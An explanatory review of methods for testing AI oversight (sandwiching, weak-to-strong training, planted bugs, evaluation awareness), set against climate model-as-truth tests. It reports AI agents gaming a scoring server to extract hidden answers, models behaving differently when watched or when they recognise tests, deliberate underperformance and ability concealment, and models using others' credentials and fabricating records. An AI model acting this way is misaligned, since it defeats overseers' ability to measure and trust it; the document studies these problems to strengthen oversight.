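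The random choice of specialist matters even more. If specialists could volunteer their easiest exclusions, they would tend to rule out the most absurd option, which the model would probably avoid even when its answer was wrong. In the extreme case, *q* is 0 and the formula gives an accuracy of 100% for a model that is wrong 30% of the time. Yin and colleagues acknowledge that experts may be biased or uncertain and that their fields may overlap, and they point to variants of the method for such cases. The method also needs a question that someone can turn into a list of options, one of which is correct.

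### Tasks beyond every expert

Sandwiching needs experts who can grade the whole task. Partitioned supervision extends the answer key to questions that no single person can answer, but it still needs specialists who together know enough. Bowman and colleagues regard sandwiching as a proxy for supervising more capable systems, because present models differ from those systems in many ways. They expect it to provide evidence about many of the difficulties of supervising such systems, but not all.

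There is a reasonable argument for extrapolating from this test to models that surpass experts. If one method brings overseers with different levels of knowledge up to expert standard in medicine, law and programming, it is not obvious why it should fail as soon as a model becomes slightly better than the best expert. The argument only holds if the method hasn't relied on the experts' knowledge along the way, which is why it matters that experts are absent from the inner loop.

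The main objection is that a model can learn to produce work that looks right to its overseers but isn't. In a sandwiching experiment, experts catch such work in step 3, and the researchers can repair the method. On tasks beyond the experts' ability, no one would notice the same fault. Experts also can't catch errors they would make themselves, so a method may pass every round and still leave those errors in place.

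The experiments have used overseers who lacked knowledge, time, a text or the ability to describe what they wanted. A future model may also reason better than people, and Khan and colleagues acknowledge that access to information is only one way for a model to be stronger than its judge. Kenton and colleagues got mixed results when judges and debaters had the same information, which suggests that a method that works for one kind of gap between overseer and model may not work for another.

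Debate over hidden stories also relied on the quotation checker. Khan and colleagues point out that without it, a debater defending the wrong answer could invent a different story and the judge could not tell. They expect other fields to need other kinds of evidence, such as experimental data in physics. For a question at the edge of knowledge, that evidence may not exist yet, or it may be as hard to judge as the answer.

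It is also unclear how well oversight works on models that deliberately mislead. Debate and consultancy partly test this by making even a normally honest model argue for falsehoods, which Bowman and colleagues consider a reason to test debate by sandwiching. But Khan and colleagues used models trained toward honesty, and they don't know whether debate would work with deceptive ones.

The test questions are also unusually convenient because each has one agreed answer and the 2022 model had in effect been trained on the multiple-choice format, which is common on the web. Bowman and colleagues expect oversight to matter most when people ask a model to do something quite different from what it was trained to do.

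## Testing AI oversight with weaker models, easier tasks and planted errors

Sandwiching takes a lot of human time, because non-experts supervise the model and experts grade the result. Researchers can save much of this time by creating the limited supervisor or the hidden answer key themselves. Some replace the human supervisor with a small language model. Others withhold the answers to the harder problems in a set, or insert errors into finished work and count how many a reviewer finds.

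### A weak model as the supervisor

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, designed a test in which a small model plays the human supervisor and a large model plays a future system that is more capable than people. It has three steps:

1. Train the small model on correct labels for a task, such as deciding whether one sentence follows from another. Measure its accuracy, then have it label new examples. Some of its labels will be wrong.
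2. Train the large model on those imperfect labels, and measure its accuracy against the correct answers.
3. Train another copy of the large model on correct labels. Its accuracy is the ceiling, an estimate of what the large model can do with perfect supervision.

The score is the performance gap recovered (PGR), which has the same form as the share of the gap closed in a sandwiching test:

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{a_{\text{weak-to-strong}} - a_{\text{weak}}}{a_{\text{ceiling}} - a_{\text{weak}}}$$

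Suppose the small model is right 60% of the time, the large model trained on its labels 80%, and the large model trained on correct labels 90%. The PGR is (80 − 60)/(90 − 60), or two thirds. The PGR becomes very sensitive to measurement error when the small model is nearly as accurate as the large model trained on correct labels. A one-point error in measuring the accuracy of the large model trained on the small model's labels changes the PGR by 0.03 in this example, but by 0.2 if the small model is right 85% of the time.

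A student can outperform its teacher because it already learned a lot in pre-training, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. The labels only need to show it which task to do. Random errors in the labels have little effect on the student, but it may learn errors that follow a simple rule. Burns and colleagues point out that a model trained to fit unlimited weak labels should imitate its supervisor perfectly, which would give a PGR of 0.

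The test used models from the GPT-4 family whose pre-training compute differed by a factor of up to ten million. These models are now old, but the pattern of results still influences the research.

| Task | PGR with plain training | What raised it |
|---|---|---|
| 22 language tasks | Over 0.2 even with very weak supervisors, often over 0.5 for the largest students | Rewarding the student for confidence in its own answers (from about 0.25 to nearly 0.8 for the widest gap) |
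| Chess puzzles | Near 0 with the smallest supervisors, over 0.4 for some small gaps | Using a chain of models, each labelling data for a larger one |
| Predicting which chatbot answer people prefer | About 0.1, almost never over 0.2 | First training the student on the answers without the preferences (0.1 to 0.2 higher) |

The preference task most closely resembles how companies train chatbots, and it had the lowest scores. Burns and colleagues concluded that ordinary training on human ratings would probably work poorly for models far more capable than people.

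Burns and colleagues often checked their methods against the correct labels during development, so they held out their largest model and about half of the language tasks from that process. They also measured how much an overseer loses by not having the correct labels. When the gap between supervisor and student was wide, the student's accuracy often rose at first and then fell as it began to copy the supervisor's errors. Using the correct labels to choose when to stop training raised the performance gap recovered (PGR) on language tasks by 15 percentage points compared with training to the end. They call this cheating, because nobody would have those labels in the real application.

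### What the strong model already knows

Burns and colleagues name two ways in which their test differs from people supervising a more capable system. The first is that a future model trained on human writing will probably be very good at predicting what people would say, so it might learn to give the answer its human supervisor expects, mistakes included. The large models in the experiment had no comparable practice at predicting small models, and larger students copied their supervisors' errors less often than smaller ones did. The test may therefore be too easy in this respect, although human errors may differ in kind from those of small models.

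The second difference is that the pre-training data may already contain the answers, because people who could do these tasks wrote much of it. A weak supervisor may only have to draw out what the model has already learned, while no one has written text that demonstrates abilities beyond human level. In one check with images, Burns and colleagues used AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, to supervise a newer model pre-trained without labels, and the newer model still did much better than AlexNet.

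Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, measured how much weak-to-strong generalization depends on pre-training. They took 471 copies of two open models, Pythia-6.9B and OLMo-7B, saved at different points in pre-training. They trained each copy on labels from a smaller model, with about a billion parameters, for two tasks that involved judging how helpful or harmless an answer was. The earliest copies did not beat the smaller model, but later ones did, and their accuracy eventually levelled off and fluctuated.

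The accuracy of a simple classifier that read the concept directly from a copy's internal state predicted these results well. For Pythia on the harmlessness task, it accounted for about 90% of the variation between copies. This is partly because the students were themselves simple classifiers on top of a frozen model. Still, the finding supports the view that weak labels mostly draw out what the model learned in pre-training.

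Yao and colleagues also proved a bound for a simplified model. If the student starts close enough to the truth, its expected squared distance from the truth after *T* training steps is at most about

$$r^T D_0 + (1 - r^T)\,D_\infty$$

where *r* is slightly below 1, $D_0$ depends on the starting point and $D_\infty$ is a floor. The student's error first falls towards the floor and then stops improving. One part of the floor grows with the square of the supervisor's systematic bias, so doubling the bias quadruples that part. Without pre-training, the student in this model learns almost nothing, even from correct labels. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, a theoretical paper from 2025, also finds that the weak model's quality limits the gain and that long training makes the student fit its errors.

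### Leaked answers

The pre-training problem is worst when the test questions are in the training data. Suppose the large model in the 60–80–90 example has memorised 30% of the test questions and answers them correctly whatever labels it is trained on. It performs as before on the rest. Its accuracy rises to 0.3 × 100 + 0.7 × 80 = 86% with weak labels and 93% with correct ones. If the small model has memorised nothing and stays at 60%, the PGR rises from 0.67 to 26/33, or 0.79, even though the supervision is no better.

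Recent experiments suggest that this can happen. For *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* (2026), researchers added copies of a mathematics test to the pre-training data of models of several sizes. Scores went up because the models had memorised the test. On modified versions of the questions, they scored no higher than models that had not seen it.

*The Impact of Post-training on Data Contamination* (2026) reports that the advantage from leaked tests survives supervised fine-tuning, the training on labelled examples that weak-to-strong tests use. The leak raised scores on those tests but not on similar ones, and on mathematics it had a larger effect on larger models. A leak could therefore help the large student more than its small supervisor, as in the example. According to *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026), some pre-trained models now reproduce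 complete test questions and reference answers that were not in their input.

Researchers can detect memorised answers by rewriting the questions. Rewriting does not remove the broader advantage that Burns and colleagues describe, because a model that learned a skill from human text will also do well on rewritten questions.

### Later tests and criticisms

Other groups have repeated the test on open models. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) covers 12 pairs of models on 15 language tasks, and attributes the gains to complementary knowledge. A student that is 60% accurate can reach 75% by learning from a 70% accurate supervisor, if each knows things the other does not. If so, a supervisor and a student that make the same mistakes have less to gain from each other.

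It is less clear how the gain changes as the gap between the models widens. On Burns and colleagues' language tasks, larger students recovered more of the performance gap, but on chess they recovered less. *Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (2025), which introduces a newer training method, reports larger improvements when the two models are closer in size. A model with 7 billion parameters gained more from a supervisor of its own size than from one with 1.5 billion. These mixed results make it hard to extrapolate to a system far more capable than its human supervisors.

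The result also depends on the data staying similar. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues (2025) found that plain weak-to-strong training fails when the data change, often leaving the student worse than its supervisors. Their alternative, which uses several weak models and learns how much to rely on each, beat other methods by over 30% on the shifted data. This matters because people would be supervising tasks unlike those they can check.

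### Automated attempts to raise the score

Because a computer can calculate the PGR without human judges, researchers can have AI agents search for better methods. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave this search to nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6. The supervisor was a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters, and the student was a newer Qwen model with 4 billion. The main task was to predict which of two chatbot answers people preferred.

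Two of the researchers first spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, after 800 hours of combined work that cost about $18,000. The comparison favors the agents, which started from the researchers' baselines and had far more working time. Still, a score of 0.97 would mean that the student performed almost as well as if it had been trained on correct labels.

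The agents also found ways to raise the score without better supervision. They had no access to the correct labels, but they could submit predictions as often as they liked to a server that returned the PGR. This let them keep the luckiest of many training runs, and even extract individual answers by changing one prediction, resubmitting and checking whether the score rose. With 1,000 test questions and a gap of 30 points between supervisor and ceiling, one more correct answer raises the PGR by about 0.003, which is enough to reveal that the new prediction is correct.

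On a second task, judging computer programs, agents ran the programs to see which worked. On a third, judging answers to mathematics problems, they noticed that the most common answer was often correct. None of the researchers had predicted these tricks. Limiting submissions stopped the tricks only when the limit was very strict, at around ten submissions over hundreds of hours.

Wen and colleagues acknowledge that the test data had effectively been used for tuning, so they applied two of the agents' methods to the mathematics and programming tasks, changing only the settings. The best method beat the human-tuned baselines on both tasks, and the other worked on mathematics but not on programming. They also tested a method that had scored 0.78 on the original task, this time using a much larger model, Claude Sonnet 4, and the company's own training system. It improved the result by 0.5 points,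 which is within the noise. The agents found methods that carry over to some new data, but the PGR of 0.97 on one pair of small models is much higher than should be expected elsewhere.

### Easier problems as the supervision

In a weak-to-strong test, the labels are unreliable throughout. People may instead be able to give reliable labels, but only for problems that are easy enough. Sun, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Easy-to-Hard Generalization*, tested whether training on such problems carries over to harder ones. They used MATH, a set of competition problems sorted into five levels of difficulty, as follows:

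1. Treat levels 1 to 3 as easy and provide their solutions. For levels 4 and 5, provide only the questions.
2. Train one model, the generator, to solve the easy problems. Train another, the evaluator, to judge whether a solution or each of its steps is correct.
3. Have the generator make many attempts at a problem, and use the evaluator to choose among them. Alternatively, use the evaluator's scores as the reward for training the generator on hard problems.
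4. Measure accuracy against the withheld answers, and compare it with a generator trained on all five levels.

The table gives the generators' accuracy on 500 test problems without an evaluator. The generators are versions of Llemma, a language model for mathematics.

| Generator | Attempts per problem | Trained on all levels | Trained on easy levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters | 1 | 31.4% | 30.0% |
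| 7 billion parameters | 256, majority vote | 41.6% | 42.4% |
| 34 billion parameters | 1 | 35.4% | 32.2% |
| 34 billion parameters | 256, majority vote | 45.6% | 43.4% |

Training only on easy problems lowered the test score by at most 3.2 points. That figure understates the loss on hard problems, because the test includes all five difficulty levels. If levels 4 and 5 make up about 55% of the test, as they do in the whole set, and the two generators did equally well on the other levels, a 3.2-point drop overall means a drop of nearly 6 points on hard problems.

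The evaluator helped more, raising accuracy to 52.5% when it chose among 1,024 attempts by the larger generator, although neither model had seen a solution to a hard problem. The smaller generator reached 34.0% after training on the evaluator's scores, beating versions trained on solutions or final answers from every level. Sun and colleagues had expected this because checking a solution is usually easier than writing one. They did not use a gap-recovered score because a model trained on easy problems sometimes beats the supposed ceiling, which would push the score above 1.

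Their test leaves out much of the difficulty of supervising work that nobody can judge. Level 5 problems are harder than level 3 problems, but they are the same kind of problem and have short answers that people can check. Some of the supervision also came from GPT-4 and ChatGPT, which wrote the solutions that the generators learned from and may have known how to solve the hard problems too. MATH has also been public for years, and it is the test that researchers planted in pre-training data for the contamination experiment described above. If a generator had already seen some of the hard problems, it could have learned their answers even though they were withheld during supervision.

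Wen and colleagues' programming task is a more recent test of this type. The models trained on easy and medium problems and were scored partly on harder ones. The researchers balanced correct and incorrect programs at each level, so a model could not guess the label from the difficulty. The agents found other shortcuts, such as grouping programs by the model that wrote them and learning which groups were usually right. On the mathematics and programming tasks, methods that relied on shortcuts also scored well on test problems that differed from the training ones. Good performance on harder problems therefore doesn't prove that a model has learned to judge correctness, because the same shortcut can work at every level.

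### Planted errors

A reviewer's job is often to find faults in a long piece of work. Counting the faults that a reviewer finds doesn't show how many remain, since no one has a complete list. If researchers insert the faults themselves, they can calculate a detection rate:

$$D = \frac{\text{planted faults found}}{\text{planted faults}}$$

The rate at which a reviewer finds planted faults is useful only if natural faults are about as easy to find as planted ones. Suppose a reviewer finds 80 of 100 planted faults, along with 40 natural ones. If the reviewer also catches 80% of the natural faults, there were 50 and 10 remain. If the reviewer catches only half, there were 80 and 40 remain.

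McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, used planted bugs to test CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 that OpenAI trained to review code. Contractors added subtle bugs to programs written by ChatGPT. They described each bug as if they had found it in a code review, and checked that an existing AI reviewer missed it in at least one of three attempts. Other contractors, with a median of five years' experience in the programming language, then reviewed the altered programs without knowing where the bugs were. They took about 50 minutes per program.

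Contractors compared the reviews four at a time, without knowing who or what had written them, and rated from 1 to 7 whether each had caught the planted bug. They also rated whether each review had missed other serious problems or reported nonexistent ones, because a long review full of complaints is more likely to mention the right one by luck. In these experiments, the models that invented more bugs also caught more real ones.

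CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT both found substantially more of the planted bugs than the contractors did, but they also invented more problems. Contractors who worked with CriticGPT wrote more thorough reviews than those working alone, and invented fewer problems than CriticGPT did by itself. McAleese and colleagues attribute the contractors' low scores mostly to shorter reviews, and also to gaps in their knowledge of particular software libraries. They note that better human reviewers surely exist.

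### Whether planted bugs resemble natural ones

McAleese and colleagues found that the planted bugs were more severe on average, and harder for people to find, than natural bugs that contractors had already caught in ChatGPT's code. Contractors preferred CriticGPT's reviews to human ones more than 80% of the time on code with planted bugs, but 63% of the time on code with natural ones.

The comparison is biased because a person had already found every natural bug in the sample. Natural bugs that people miss could be as hard to find as the planted ones, or harder. McAleese and colleagues looked for some by running CriticGPT on ChatGPT answers that a contractor had rated flawless. When it reported a problem, contractors who read its review agreed in 24% of cases that the answer deserved a substantially lower rating. When a second contractor rated such answers without a review, the figure was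 6%. CriticGPT probably found real faults, but the two figures are not directly comparable because the first covers only answers that CriticGPT had criticised. Some contractors may also have accepted a convincing but mistaken criticism.

Training on planted bugs also made the reviewer more specialised. Most of CriticGPT's training data contained them, and its performance relative to ChatGPT was better on planted bugs than on natural ones. It had learned not to mention many types of error that were rare among the planted bugs. But in automated scoring, a version trained without planted bugs did much worse on both kinds. McAleese and colleagues think this is because contractors agree less about which review is better when they have no known bug to look for.

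The most direct check used errors that ChatGPT had made naturally, with automated tests as a reliable answer key. McAleese and colleagues collected pairs of ChatGPT solutions to difficult programming problems, in which one solution passed the tests and the other failed. Contractors had 20 minutes to pick the correct one without running the code. Reviews from an early critic model did not significantly improve their choices, so in this case a higher detection rate on planted bugs did not lead to better judgements about which program worked. The critic was at a disadvantage, because the researchers had sampled many solutions to find pairs that were hard to tell apart but gave it only one attempt at each.

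McAleese and colleagues suggest training models to plant the bugs, which might make the bugs more like the errors that models make on their own. Their programs were short, and they did not study bugs spread across many lines or files, which may be harder both to plant convincingly and to find.

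## How the climate tests and the AI tests differ

Climate scientists and AI researchers both score a method against an answer the method has not seen, but they get that answer in different ways. The table compares a model-as-truth test with sandwiching and the weak-to-strong test. This comparison is an inference from the published procedures, and neither group of researchers makes it.

| | Model-as-truth test | Sandwiching | Weak-to-strong test |
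|---|---|---|---|
| What researchers test | A way of weighting, adjusting or learning from climate models | A way for non-experts to supervise an AI model | A way of training a strong model on unreliable labels |
| Stand-in truth | One climate model's output | Experts' answers or grades | Correct labels |
| What they withhold | The stand-in's future | The experts' answers and advice | The correct labels, during the strong model's training |
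| How often the truth changes | Every round, with a new stand-in | Questions and people change, but the kind of answer key usually doesn't | Tasks and pairs of models change, but the key is always a set of labels |
| Baseline | The unadjusted ensemble | Non-experts alone, and the model alone | The weak model alone |
| Step to real use | From a simulated climate to the Earth | From tasks that experts can judge to tasks that nobody can | From small models supervising large ones to people supervising more capable systems |

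In a climate test, the model treated as the truth simulates the Earth imperfectly, but researchers have its whole future, including the decades and emissions scenarios they want to make predictions for. The main risk for a climate method is that the Earth differs from every model. In an AI test, the answer key is usually right but covers only tasks that someone can already check, so the main risk for an oversight method is that harder tasks differ from the ones in the test.

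### Extrapolating in time and in difficulty

In climate science, a model-as-truth test includes the extrapolation researchers care about, so a method that works only in a mild climate is likely to fail. Researchers can also state how far they are extrapolating, in years or in watts per square metre, and choose a scenario that extends that far.

AI researchers have no comparable unit for difficulty. The MATH problems are labeled with five levels, but nobody knows how many more levels lie between a level 5 problem and a proof that no mathematician can check. A problem that is hard for people may be easy for a model. Researchers can use computing power as a rough scale in weak-to-strong tests, but the results follow no single trend that they could extend.

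Some researchers have used theory to predict how oversight will change as AI systems improve. Engels and others (2025), cited in Mahran's *What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026), treat oversight as a game between players of unequal ability and predict how the chance of success falls as the gap grows. Researchers can check this prediction only on systems they can already supervise, so applying it to stronger systems assumes that the same relationship holds. Climate scientists make a similar assumption when they apply a relationship found in models to the Earth, but they sometimes have a physical reason to expect it to hold, as with Arctic sea ice, which AI researchers seldom have.

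### One kind of answer key

In the climate rotation, a different model serves as the truth in each round, which exposes a method that suits only one kind of climate. Sandwiching experiments vary the questions and the people instead. The 2022 experiment by Bowman and colleagues used only multiple-choice questions. An oversight method could work well in that format and fail on open-ended work, and adding more multiple-choice questions would not reveal the problem.

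AI researchers could also vary the truth. Zhou and colleagues paired each website with one requirements document and one opening request, such as "I want to build a recipe-sharing platform", but many different documents are consistent with that request. Researchers could simulate several users who make the same request but have different target documents. A method that merely guesses a typical website would score well for some users and badly for others, so the spread in its scores would show how much it had learned from the users' answers.

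McAleese and colleagues already used several kinds of answer key in their code-review experiments. The AI reviewer looked strongest on planted bugs, so testing it only on those would have overstated its ability.

AI tests have the advantage of larger samples. With 1,000 independent questions and a true accuracy of 80%, chance typically shifts the measured accuracy by about 1.3 percentage points, compared with 7 points for coverage measured on 33 climate models. AI researchers can therefore detect differences between methods that are too small to detect with 33 climate models.

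### Systems that can recognise a test

Treating a climate model's simulation as the truth doesn't change its output, because the modelling centre has already finished running it. An AI system, however, receives the test as its input, and it may respond differently if the input looks like a test or if someone can check its answers. Researchers call the ability to recognise a test "evaluation awareness".

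Current models can often tell tests from real use. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) collected 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked 12 models to tell them apart. They scored each model by AUROC, the chance that it rated a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one. Guessing gives 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model in each commercial family scored highest. These models were asked directly, and a model may not consider the question unprompted.

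An AI model's behaviour can also depend on whether it is told it may be monitored. Fadelli's *AI models can answer differently when told they are being watched* describes an experiment in which ten models chose between following a rule and acting on a value such as sympathy. The researchers told the models either that their answers might be monitored or that they would not be. The gap in rule-following between the two conditions, averaged over 32 values, ranged from about 5 to 50 percentage points across the models.

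Anthropic found signs of a similar effect when it tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. According to Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested*, the model called out the test or refused to answer about 13% of the time. When researchers suppressed internal features linked to fake or suspicious content, misaligned behaviour became more frequent in some cases. Even then, the model behaved at least as well as earlier Claude models, so awareness of being tested explained only part of its improvement.

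Awareness of being tested can also make a model look worse than it is. *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026), an article on the Argentine news site Infobae, reports Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen's comparison of six OpenAI models. The models respected warnings 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points less often in a safety test than in similar real use. Their written reasoning mentioned a test in 57.0% to 83.7% of test runs, compared with 4.6% to 23.5% of real ones.

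The models' guesses about the purpose of the test mattered most. Models succeeded in 61.3% of runs where they correctly identified the purpose as respecting warnings, but in only 22.8% of runs where they took it to be resisting malicious instructions, perhaps because the warning then looked like a trick. Hsu and Arnesen could match test cases to real ones only approximately, but their results suggest that researchers can't correct for models' awareness of being tested by assuming that test scores are always too good.

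Researchers also lack a reliable way to tell whether a model recognised a particular test. They usually count how often its written reasoning mentions being tested, which gives only a lower bound on how often it recognises tests. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites figures from the UK AI Security Institute for two Claude models. When asked after the interaction, Opus 4.6 identified tests 45.5% of the time, up from 12.5% for Opus 4.5. But it mentioned unprompted that it was being tested 2.3% of the time, down from 11.0%. A developer who tracked only unprompted mentions would have concluded that awareness had fallen.

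Donnelly and colleagues also tried to detect when a model recognises a test without saying so. They trained an open model to print a section sign in its answer whenever it recognised a test, and to leave the recognition out of its reasoning. Three kinds of method that read the model's internal activity all failed to predict the sign reliably. The case was artificial, and in some respects easy, because the model relied on conspicuous cues. With no extra instructions, it printed the sign on 91% of questions from MMLU, the exam set that Bowman and colleagues had used for sandwiching, and on 8% of real conversations. Training on similar benchmarks probably raised the MMLU figure.

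What a model writes can also differ from what it represents internally. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) examined six open models and found that a simple classifier could tell tests from real use based on each model's internal activity. However, the classifier's rating of how test-like a prompt was barely predicted whether the model would mention a test, with correlations below 0.19.

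Experiments that suppress a model's awareness of being tested also have a flaw, because the intervention may change the model's behaviour directly. In *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention*, Feng, Minegishi and colleagues (2026) altered 5,000 neurons linked to mentions of tests. The mentions almost disappeared, and one model, QwQ-32B, also refused harmful requests less often. The missing mentions explained only 4% to 10% of the drop in refusals, while about half came from those neurons' direct contribution to refusing.

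Heidari and colleagues describe an outside evaluator that declined to assess a frontier model's alignment because the model mentioned being tested so often. Kumari reports in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* that Anthropic acknowledges in its 2026 Risk Report that models may recognise tests more consistently than researchers believe, which would weaken the evidence from their behaviour.

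These studies mostly measured refusals, rule-following and similar behaviour, so they don't show how much a model's awareness of being tested would shift the score in a sandwiching or weak-to-strong test. The effect is probably small when the model only has to supply facts, but it could be large when researchers are testing whether an oversight method catches a model that misleads its overseers, because a model that recognises the test may not try to mislead them during it.

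### Work without an agreed answer

Once a climate model has been chosen to stand in for the truth, anyone can read off how much it warms by 2090, even if climate scientists disagree about which model to trust. Some AI work has no such number. In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) examine plans to have AI agents do AI safety research. They argue that much of this research consists of "hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks", which have no clear criteria for success and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. One example is deciding how much an experiment on a small model reveals about whether a more capable one will pursue hidden goals. Some fuzzy tasks, such as identifying a bus in a photograph, are not hard to supervise, because people do them reliably.

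Combining the results of many studies is another such task. Suppose ten studies each suggest that a new model is safe, and each has a 10% chance of being misleading. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten mislead is one in ten billion. If half of each study's 10% comes from one assumption they all share, the chance is at least 5%. Bowkis and colleagues expect AI agents to make this problem worse, because copies of one agent share their training and may make the same mistakes. Climate models can also share errors, but climate scientists can at least look up which models share code.

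Bowkis and colleagues propose testing oversight on fuzzy tasks that are easy for a specialist to judge but hard for other people, a form of sandwiching. This doesn't help with questions on which specialists are also unreliable. They also suggest using research projects that finished after the tested model's training data ends, so that the results can't be in that data. ClimateBench v2.0 similarly reserves the observations after 2015 for testing. More finished projects are available for testing models with older training data, but those models are usually less capable.

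The results of a finished project are also only as reliable as the field that produced them. Bowkis and colleagues mention the luminiferous aether, the medium that many 19th-century physicists believed carried light. A test that used the physics of 1880 as its answer key would have rewarded an AI system for accepting the aether.

### What an evaluator can certify

Even an agreed answer key is of limited use if the evaluator can't tell a good answer from a bad one. Mahran builds a theory on this point, describing an evaluator by the groups of inputs it can't tell apart and asking what it can learn about another system by grading that system's replies.

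In Mahran's worked example, a judge grades solutions that have a final answer from 0 to 9 and either valid or flawed reasoning. The judge reads only the final answer, so it sorts the 20 possible solutions into ten pairs and can't tell the two in a pair apart. It tests an examinee by sending it a solution and asking for a reply that looks the same to the judge. An examinee that misreads every 8 as a 3 must give the same reply to an 8 as to a 3, so it fails at least once if the judge tries both. An examinee that also reads the reasoning can pass every time, but so can one that reads only the final answer, and the judge can't tell which it is testing.

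Passing an AI test shows that the examinee makes at least the distinctions the judge makes, and the examinee may make more. Harder questions don't raise this minimum if the judge still reads only the final answer. A second judge helps only if it distinguishes solutions that the first treats as the same. If the first reads only final answers, a judge that reads only the reasoning would help, but another that reads only final answers would add nothing. A near-duplicate climate model adds little to an ensemble for a similar reason.

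If a capable model exactly imitates a weaker one, it conceals its extra abilities, and no evaluator can tell the two apart from their behaviour. Mahran concludes that a safety argument that uses only behaviour to show a model lacks an ability must assume the model is cooperating.

The argument depends on several assumptions:

- The same input always produces the same reply, and the system carries no memory from one question to the next.
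- A system either separates two inputs completely or not at all.
- The evaluator tests every relevant pair of inputs, which Mahran concedes is infeasible in practice.
- A system that conceals an ability knows how its target behaves and can compute the imitation.

Random replies weaken the result only slightly. Mahran proves that a system that confuses two inputs has at most a one-in-four chance of passing on both. If the evaluator repeats the pair *m* times, the chance falls to at most $4^{-m}$, which is under 0.1% for five repetitions.

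The argument is sound given its assumptions, and its main conclusion follows fairly directly from the premise that a judge cannot act on differences it doesn't perceive. The theory shows that a perfect imitation of a weaker model exists, but not that a model could find it, which is the practical question. Mahran discusses a 2025 study by Tice and others in which adding random noise to the weights significantly raised the scores of models instructed to underperform, in all 17 combinations of model and benchmark. This doesn't contradict the theory, which covers only the behaviour of an unchanged model, but it shows that evaluators with access to a model's weights have other options.

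The limit also assumes an evaluator with fixed abilities, whereas oversight methods try to improve those abilities. The quotation checker in Khan and colleagues' debates let judges separate real quotations from invented ones, and running a program reveals failures that reading it might miss. Mahran's theory allows for this by counting a judge with a new tool as a sharper evaluator. He also notes that his result does not model debate, in which two systems argue against each other before a judge. The argument is therefore a reason not to certify from behaviour alone that a model lacks an ability, but it doesn't show that overseers can't verify the answers they receive.

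### Climate practices that AI researchers could adopt

Holding out whole families of related models, as climate researchers do, would make AI tests more demanding. AI researchers could tune an oversight method on the models of all developers but one, score it on the remaining developer's models, and repeat this for each developer. This would reveal methods that work only on the models used to build them. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues found that a fixed set of questions for detecting evaluation awareness could understate a model's AUROC by up to 0.08 compared with questions chosen for that model. Similarly, in the automated search by Wen and colleagues, a method that had worked on small models brought no clear gain on a much larger one.

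Holding out families of models would not remove errors that come from human writing, which all developers use to train their models. Only a few companies build the most capable models, so the average would also come from only a few rounds of testing.

AI researchers could also use a newer generation of models, as O'Reilly and colleagues did, by fixing every detail of an oversight method and then applying it to a model released later. The newer model would be the system under supervision instead of the truth, so the researchers would still need a separate set of correct answers. Repeating this with each release would show how quickly the method loses accuracy as models improve. It could also expose outdated tests, since Infobae reports that an environment that seems realistic to one generation may look artificial to the next.

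This would still measure only small steps in ability, all within the range where an answer key exists. A drop in accuracy could come from the model's greater skill or its greater awareness of tests, and the score alone would not show which. The newer model may also have read about the method during training.

Climate scientists score the width of a predicted range as well as its centre, and AI researchers could similarly score overseers' confidence as well as their answers. Bowman and colleagues measured calibration error, the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy over five levels of confidence. Working with the model raised individual participants' calibration error from 6 to 12 points on MMLU but lowered it from 17 to 7 on the timed reading questions. A Brier score would combine accuracy and confidence in one measure. Its penalty is 0.98 for a wrong verdict given with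 99% confidence, but only 0.36 for one given with 60% confidence.

Overseers with well-calibrated confidence know which answers to pass to someone else. But calibration on checkable questions may not carry over to harder ones, where a persuasive wrong answer may be more difficult to spot. Researchers can't measure calibration or accuracy on the harder questions because they can't check the answers.

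An average can also hide cases where a method does harm, so Brunner and colleagues examined the cases in which weighting made a climate projection worse. AI researchers could report, for each task and model, how often an oversight method leaves people less accurate than they were alone. They could also search for failures deliberately. According to Infobae, OpenAI does this by giving auditing agents large amounts of computing power, and the agents have found models that used other people's credentials and fabricated records without telling the user. Bowkis and colleagues propose an exercise in which one team prompts an agent to hide errors in a collection of research papers and another team tries to find them with AI help.

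A search that finds no failures is only weak evidence that failures are rare. If 300 independent attempts produce none, the true failure rate could still be as high as 1%, and that figure applies only to situations like those tested. The teams can also count only the failures that someone recognises, so they miss any error that every reviewer would accept.
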